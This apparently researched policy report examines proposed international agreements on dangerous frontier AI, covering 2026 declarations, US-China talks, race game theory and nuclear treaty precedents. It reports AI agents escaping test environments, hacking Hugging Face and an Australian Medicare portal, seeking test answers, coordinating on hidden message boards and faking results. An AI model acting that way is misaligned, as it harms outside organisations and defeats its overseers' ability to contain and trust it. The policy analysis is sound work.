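# An international agreement on dangerous AI: shared definitions, shared controls, and the countries that stay outside

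## What is being proposed and where governments stand

Under an international agreement on dangerous AI, states would agree on which AI abilities could cause severe harm and what each state must do once a system has them. No binding agreement of this kind exists as of early December 2026. Many scientists, some AI companies and a growing number of governments want one. The United States and China, which lead AI development, have signed neither of the main declarations that other governments issued in 2026.

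The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model is not built for one job. The same model can draft a contract, write software and discuss a paper on virology, so people can learn little from its intended use about the harm it could do, and someone has to test for that harm.

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause severe harm if a person misused it or if people lost control of it. One example is helping someone make a biological weapon. Few people have the necessary knowledge and skill, and a model that could coach a beginner through the work and spot mistakes would increase the number of people able to try. Another is autonomous cyber attack, in which the system finds the weak points of a computer network and breaks in without a person directing each step. A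 third is escape from human control. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) describes this as an AI that keeps running by evading human monitoring and shutdown mechanisms, so that regaining control becomes extremely hard.

AI systems have already carried out cyber attacks of this sort. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that its AI agents (systems that take actions on a computer in pursuit of a goal) had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. These incidents also involve the control problem to some degree, since OpenAI's agents left the environment their developers had confined them to, but that is far from a system nobody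 can switch off.

### Treaties, declarations and consent

Governments can record what they agree in a treaty or in a political declaration. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that accept it, which are called its parties. A government usually accepts a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature alone does not make the state a party. A political declaration is a promise that creates no legal obligations. Leaders can sign one quickly without asking a parliament, and a government that later breaks the promise has not broken the law.

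Companies can sign declarations, as several did in 2026, but they do not normally become parties to treaties. A treaty applies to them only through the domestic laws that its parties pass.

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, even a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. Under Article 35, such a state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. If twenty countries ratified an AI treaty, a laboratory in a twenty-first could therefore carry on as before without its government breaching the treaty. Which countries join matters about as much as the treaty's content.

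One binding treaty on AI exists, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the convention in September 2024, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Japan and Canada signed on 11 February 2025, bringing the number of signatories to 13, including the European Union, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Signs 1st Int'l Treaty on AI*.

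The convention cannot serve the purpose of the 2026 proposals. Its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. These exemptions exclude many of the settings where a government might itself build or use a dangerous system. The convention also has a different subject, since its parties undertake to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no threshold (the stated point at which a rule begins to apply to an AI system) based on what a model can do, so no new rule would apply to a model that gained the ability to help with a pathogen.

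Nothing inherently prevents the United States and China from signing the same agreement on AI. Both were among the 28 states that accepted a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain in November 2023, as Dawn's *UK, US, China sign safety pledge at AI summit* reported. The declaration was not binding.

### The Norwegian and Finnish call

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The summer's incidents and alarm inside the industry strongly influenced the timing. Earlier that month, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, The Straits Times reported.

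The text is short, and its requests go to three different audiences. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives them in full:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see to it that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and on evaluation they trust.
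- UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the third request is only for governments to "explore" such an institution, which could take a long time. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, the signatories did not name the thresholds, create an agency or set up compulsory testing. Governments would still have to negotiate all of that. Campaigners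 had hoped for much faster progress; supporters of the Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026.

The first request has two weaknesses. It is addressed to companies, but only a law can make testing mandatory for all of them. It also asks for tests before deployment but does not ask companies to contain a model while they test it. The July attack on Hugging Face began during testing, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environment, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late for the incidents that moved these leaders to act.

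Twenty-two people signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The group is mostly European (including Germany, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands), but it also includes Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21. The text stayed open to new endorsements, which may explain the difference. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch.

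UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day and repeated its call for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He also welcomed the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which could provide shared evidence for any later negotiation. In Cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the European Union and the United States could already act by enforcing their existing laws.

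Two days after the launch, on 23 September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed a UN Security Council meeting on AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The Council is the nearest thing to a way around the rule of consent. Every UN member has agreed, in the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions, so a binding resolution on AI could apply to states that would never sign a treaty. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a resolution, so either of the two governments that have not signed could block it.

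### The Paris Call

France had stayed out of the Norwegian and Finnish text. On 9 November 2026 its president, Emmanuel Macron, held a separate meeting with around 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them on video. The meeting produced a second declaration, which his office, the Élysée, published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Sources disagree on who signed the declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Japan, however, declined to join. Its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, told reporters on 10 November that Tokyo was still considering its response and should not prejudge any particular approach, according to ASCII. The Dutch government probably mistook the attendance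 list for the list of signatories. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that leaders of eight countries joined Macron's meeting, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list. Al Bayan gives six signatories, namely Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Six is the safer number, since BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists the same countries.

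Five of those six had already signed in September, so the only state the Paris Call added was France. It did not include Germany, Spain, Singapore, South Africa or most of the other countries that had backed the earlier text.

The Paris Call added ten companies as signatories: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri) also joined, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

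The Paris text is more specific than the September one, and treaty drafters could reuse parts of it. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is meant to focus on loss of control and on misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These risks are close to the three examples above. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that people can compare them. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use", which are stages that a test before deployment does not cover. Policy makers commit to confidential channels for whistleblowers.

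Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they seem to be the ones who judge when that is. On incident reports, the signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also acknowledge the risk that users will remove the built-in protections from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, but they make no definite commitment to address it.

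The declaration's biggest gap for this report is that it sets no common floor, meaning a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it that all parties accept while each stays free to be stricter. Signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so each country decides which standards apply. Two signatories could test the same model, reach opposite conclusions and both be keeping their promise. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted the absence of shared risk limits. BetaKit observed that it is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

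### The United States and China

The United States and China held their own talks while other governments were collecting signatures. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met later that week and agreed to set up the channel. The White House added that both would now call the technology "super intelligence". By 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik had reported, citing Bessent, that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026) links to that report.

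Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentions such an agreement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

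This is a poor basis for further agreement. With an oral understanding that one side describes on television, nobody can say what counts as "major" or what a human must do to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not apply to a company that trained a model able to design a pathogen.

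Still, it is evidence of what the two governments will consider. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not at the price of "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). VOA reported that at the same summit he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two statements are consistent if he objects mainly to a world body and much less to rules themselves. On that reading, a deal between the two governments is possible, but the kind of institution Støre and Stubb want is not, at least under this president. However, this reading rests on a few remarks to reporters, and Bessent also set a limit. He told CNBC that human control of major military operations had nothing to do with competition, and that in the AI race itself the United States "must stay ahead".

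The United States does sign texts about AI with other countries when they help it in that race. On 15 November, four days before Shenzhen, the State Department released the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States, Japan, Britain and seven other countries agreed to protect the technologies and infrastructure behind AI supply chains. They had China in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security*. Britain and Japan signed the declaration within a week of leaving the Paris Call unsigned. This suggests that some American allies find it easier to accept a text on security from China than one on the safety of AI models, although Japan, at least, had said it was still considering the Paris Call.

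The next scheduled meeting is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, under the American presidency. Trump has said that Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A broad G20 text on AI looks unlikely. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported, citing unnamed sources, that Washington had removed much of the substance from the agenda and that the summit would serve mainly as the setting for another meeting between the two leaders. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a leading topic, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

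## Deciding whether an international agreement is needed

The governments that signed the New York and Paris texts assume that countries cannot deal with dangerous AI one by one. The United States rejects that assumption. The argument for an agreement is easier to judge with its premises written out:

1. An AI system that a company develops in one country can harm people in another, and the second country's own laws may not prevent it.
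2. Some developers and governments would like to be more cautious, but they fear that their rivals will not be, so they carry on.
3. Rivals could promise each other to hold back, but without a shared definition of the danger nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping the promise.

The conclusion is that states need an agreement that defines the danger and lets them check on one another. The premises appeal to different countries. Harm from abroad gives Australia or Norway a reason to want rules, while fear of a rival might lead the United States or China to accept them.

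### Harm that crosses borders

In the best-documented case, early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the events from documents the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

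Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs, but the company did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

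The attack on Hugging Face in July was much more serious, but it is weaker evidence for this premise because one American company's agents attacked another American company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes Hugging Face as a US technology firm. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were after the answers to a cyber security test called ExploitGym and had no malicious aim. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

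The attack shows how hard it can be to trace an agent. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the agents had belonged to a company in an unfriendly country, and that company had chosen to stay quiet, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

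There are other cases, though most are less well documented. A swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to exchange messages, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that by 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

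So harm can cross borders, and the affected government may know nothing about it. But none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The claim that severe harm would cross borders rests on reasoning about what future systems could do. That reasoning is strong for biological weapons, because a contagious disease spreads wherever people travel. The incidents give it some support for cyber attacks, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon reach comparable capabilities.

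It is less clear that only an international agreement would help. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion, and the government set up a task force to consider whether the agent's actions broke the law and whether the law is still adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. An American law requiring developers to contain their models during testing could also have protected Australia without a treaty. But American legislators answer to American voters, who lose little when an agent breaks into a server in Canberra. An agreement would give Australia a way to ask for protection that American politics may not provide by itself.

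### Why a cautious state might still race

In September Dario Amodei told the UN Security Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. But he said the risks were bigger than any one company and called for common global standards for testing, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that governments should not believe companies that claim to be trapped in a race. In his view, the race comes from the companies' own choices.

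Some evidence supports Bengio's view, because OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after the Hugging Face attack even though no agreement required it to. But a company gives up much less by delaying after an embarrassing accident than by staying behind a rival for years.

An invented example shows when a rival's conduct determines whether an agreement is needed. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and A's result comes first in each cell.

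| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing is the better choice for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone to hold back would not help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

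Now suppose that if at least one state races, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that takes 10 points from each state. This lowers each state's expected payoff by 2 points in every cell except the one where both hold back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 2 by racing, so A should hold back too. If B races, A gets −1 by racing and −2 by holding back, so A should race. Each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game. An agreement could do the most good here, because each state only needs to be confident that the other will hold back, and neither has to give up anything it would prefer to keep.

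How confident A must be that B will hold back depends on the risk of catastrophe. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back gives A an average of 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), and racing gives it 2*q* − (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above 50%. If the chance of catastrophe were 40%, *q* would only need to be above 25%. At 12.5%, *q* would need to be above 80%. At 10% or less, holding back would never be the better choice, however confident A was, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

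All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance of a catastrophe or how much a government would value winning. Two of the assumptions matter a lot.

One assumption is that a single racing state is as dangerous as two. If the chance of catastrophe were 35% with two racing states but still 20% with one, A would get −2.5 by racing against a racing B and −2 by holding back. A should then hold back whatever B did, even without an agreement.

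The other assumption is that both states see the same risk. If A put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, it would race, and B would then race too, even if B still put the chance at 20%. The American government may well be in A's position. Trump has mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all" and told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. Evidence that changed its estimate of the risk would do more to dissuade such a government from racing than assurances about China, which would have little effect.

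### When an agreement between two rivals would last

In the example above, each state chooses only once, but a state can also sign an agreement and break it later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) analyses when a state would gain from doing so. The paper is about a proposed kind of AI chip with a tamper-resistant processor attached, which could prove to outsiders how someone had used the chip or block forbidden computations. Its stability analysis also applies to other forms of verification.

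They set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. An uncontrolled race has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe, and the state that breaks the agreement first has a probability *w* of winning the race that follows, if no catastrophe happens. Neither state gains by breaking the agreement as long as

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* < 1.

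Aarne and Petrie's example sets *U* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%. The agreement is then stable if the first state to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. They based the 10% partly on a 2023 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reasoned that a race without coordination would be riskier than that, and that the researchers had probably not counted lesser disasters such as a war between great powers.

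The choice of 1.5 for *U* is harder to defend. It is a compromise between states that care little for gains beyond what they have, for which *U* would be near 1, and states that value every extra bit of territory and resources equally, for which *U* could be anywhere from 2 to 10. If *U* is 2, the limit on *w* falls from 74% to about 56%, barely above the roughly 50% chance a state would have even if its cheating were discovered immediately. A higher risk can offset this. With *U* still at 2, raising *p* to a third brings the limit back to 75%.

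The analysis also treats defeat by a rival state as no better than extinction, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If defeat were instead worth half as much as keeping the agreement, the limit in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%.

Verification matters because it lowers *w*. If one side detects cheating within days, the cheater gains only a short head start. But an agreement that relied on verification alone would leave each side with large numbers of unrestricted chips, which it could turn to forbidden training overnight. Aarne and Petrie warn that such an agreement could unravel suddenly and set off a race more dangerous than the one it replaced.

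The alternative is to build the rules into the chips, so that no state can simply walk away. But a state that secretly found a way round the restrictions could ignore them while its rivals remained bound, and *w* could be very high. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements resting on verification would probably be more stable, because the other side can respond immediately. They make an exception for a world in which a few hours of cheating could give a state a decisive advantage, which they did not find plausible in 2025. A drafter should probably choose verification, but should also plan for the agreement's collapse, for instance by including a procedure for restoring inspections after a suspected breach.

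A state that is well ahead has less reason to join. Aarne and Petrie suggest that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might find an agreement worthwhile. With the values in their own example it would not, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for an agreement. To prefer the agreement, the leader would have to put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or above 37.5% if it valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5. Trump says that the United States leads China "by a lot". The state that is behind could offer concessions to encourage the leader to join, though Aarne and Petrie do not say what these might be.

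### Telling whether a rival has kept its promise

Two countries can verify compliance with an agreement only if they agree on what counts as a breach. The Medicare case shows how easily they could disagree. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, rated the incident's impact as low. Marles called it both relatively minor and "utterly unacceptable". If the United States had promised to prevent "serious" incidents abroad, Australia could have accused it of breaking that promise, and the United States could have denied this by quoting Australian officials.

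Companies face the same difficulty. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to develop a standard for its voluntary disclosures and would welcome a mandatory one because it would set clear expectations.

If an agreement is vague, a state may mistake its rival's permitted work for cheating and start racing, or it may miss real cheating until the rival is far ahead. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their formula leaves out this ambiguity. It treats every state as either keeping or breaking the agreement, while real conduct ranges from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Without a shared definition, states could still use their intelligence agencies to judge each other by their own standards, but an honest state could never be sure of meeting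 its rival's standards.

The premise about definitions is therefore sound, but inspectors need access as well as a definition of what to look for. Australia would have had no trouble recognising the breach of its portal if it had known about it in June. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder. Such access would be hard to get from a company and much harder to get from a rival state.

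### The objections

The strength of the objections depends on how demanding the agreement is. A light agreement might require parties to report incidents, warn affected countries and share testing methods. A strict one might cap or halt the training of some models, or require limits built into chips.

If the American objection is correct, it defeats both. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that each country should legislate for its own people. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reported that he saw no reason to constrain the technology "with new global governance structures". He wants bodies like the Council to share best practices instead, and he cited domestic measures such as work with developers on testing and clearinghouses for software vulnerabilities.

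The record on incident reporting gives this position some support. After the criticism over Medicare, OpenAI changed its practice and alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours, without a treaty. But a company can drop a voluntary practice, and a foreign government has little say in whether it does. The position is weakest on the race, because shared practice can teach a state how to be careful but cannot assure it that its rival is being careful too. The American objection is also aimed mainly at a global regulator, and a light agreement to share practices and report incidents would not need one.

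Another objection is that an agreement would restrain only cautious states. In the second table, a state that holds back alone gets −2, the worst result there, so a strict agreement with this flaw would leave those states worse off than no agreement. Drafters can reduce this risk by making the duties conditional. The agreement could take effect only once certain states had ratified it, and a party could suspend its duties if another broke them.

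Conditions do not help against people who have no wish to be careful. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that others might do intentionally what OpenAI's agents had done by accident. No agreement between governments binds a criminal group, and a government planning an attack can refuse to sign or cheat. To that extent the objection holds against any agreement, although the parties could still make it harder for such groups to obtain a dangerous model. The objection is weakest against duties that would benefit a state even if no other state performed them. Containing models during tests is one such duty, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems as well as other people's.

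The remaining objections apply mostly to strict agreements. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express, and developers themselves certainly understand it poorly. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. The people who led the response to a security incident in early July did not know the message board existed. If a developer can miss the danger in its own systems, a treaty drafter is unlikely to define it correctly at the first attempt.

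Poor understanding is a good reason not to write fixed limits into a treaty or into hardware. Aarne and Petrie concede that a chip may be unable to tell whether a computation is dangerous, because misuse often depends on what people later do with the result. They also expect parties to renegotiate technical thresholds as the technology changes. Reporting and investigating incidents is still worthwhile, since that is how understanding improves.

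Restrictions also reduce AI's benefits. In February 2026 Kratsios said that AI adoption "cannot lead to a brighter future" under bureaucratic oversight and centralised control, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Badly designed protections can obstruct defenders as well as attackers. For example, Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that the company had relied on a Chinese model to help fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted.

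The second table gives a rough limit on how burdensome an agreement can be. Each party scores only 1 point more when both hold back than when it races alone, so both would have a reason to break an agreement whose restrictions lowered their scores by more than that. Incident reports would lower them very little. A long halt to training could easily lower them too much, unless the parties believed the risk was well above 20%.

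Finally, a treaty might entrench the lead of the countries now ahead in AI. António Guterres has warned that a handful of countries must not decide the future of AI, and a treaty that two or three leading states wrote for everyone would let them do so. A ceiling on capabilities that applied to everyone would narrow the gap between countries, because those behind could catch up while the leaders stood still, but letting only existing developers work above the ceiling would make the gap permanent.

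It also matters who can change the rules. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring every major state to approve each update to the rules in the chips, which would stop one state or bloc from turning the system against the others. But if the old rules expired before the states agreed on new ones, the chips could lock down, and any state could demand concessions in return for its approval. A light agreement raises few of these problems because it gives nobody control over another country's chips.

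## What nuclear agreements show

The first attempt at nuclear control failed partly because the Soviet Union, which did not yet have an atomic bomb, did not trust the United States, the only country that did. In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before the controls were settled, and would not give up its veto. The talks on the Baruch Plan ended without agreement, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

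The order of the steps did as much damage as their content. An AI deal between the United States and China could fail the same way if China had to stop catching up before the United States gave anything up.

Most governments eventually accepted a much less ambitious treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and tried to stop other countries from getting any.

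### The bargain

The NPT divides its parties into nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the UN's disarmament office publishes it, has eleven articles, and five of them contain the bargain:

- Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other country to make them.
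- Under Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire them.
- Under Article III, those other parties also accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- Under Article IV, every party keeps the right to nuclear energy, and parties that have the technology promise to help the rest.
- Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

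Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for the last promise, that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. *Is the NPT unraveling?*, a study of statements at the treaty's conferences, explains that few people in the 1960s expected the other countries to do without the bomb forever while a select group kept it. The disarmament promise is the weaker of the two because Article VI sets no deadline and nobody can check whether the United States is negotiating in good faith, whereas an inspector can check whether Sweden has diverted plutonium from a reactor.

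The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. One strength of this definition is that a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and its date is hard to dispute. The cut-off had passed eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush a test to join the privileged group.

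The drawback is that the group cannot grow unless the parties amend the treaty. India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by disarming or by persuading the parties to amend it. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Even then it binds only the states that ratify it. The parties have never amended the NPT. The difficulty of amendment does little harm when the definition is a date in the past, but a threshold for AI systems written into a treaty with the same amendment rule could become obsolete before the parties first voted on changing it.

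A party can leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

### How inspectors turn danger into kilograms

Nuclear inspectors track the material a government would need to build a bomb, because they cannot measure whether it wants one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs this system of accounting and inspection, known as nuclear safeguards. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the agency dates from 1957, more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The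 NPT's drafters could therefore assign inspections to an existing body, an option the drafters of an AI treaty would not have today.

The basic unit is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and uranium counts as highly enriched at 20% or more.

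The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
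| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume the worst case, in which the state already has the necessary plants, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials and has finished every other part of the bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that, under these assumptions, the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, so inspectors need to check materials more often the closer they are to a bomb. The agency's traditional goals were one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. By the agency's own estimate, monthly checks were already too slow for metal, since a state could finish the parts between two checks.

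Significant quantities can be counted at any level of enrichment. At 60%, about 42 kg of uranium contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 that makes up one significant quantity. Iran had roughly 440 kg of uranium at that level in June 2025, or more than ten significant quantities.

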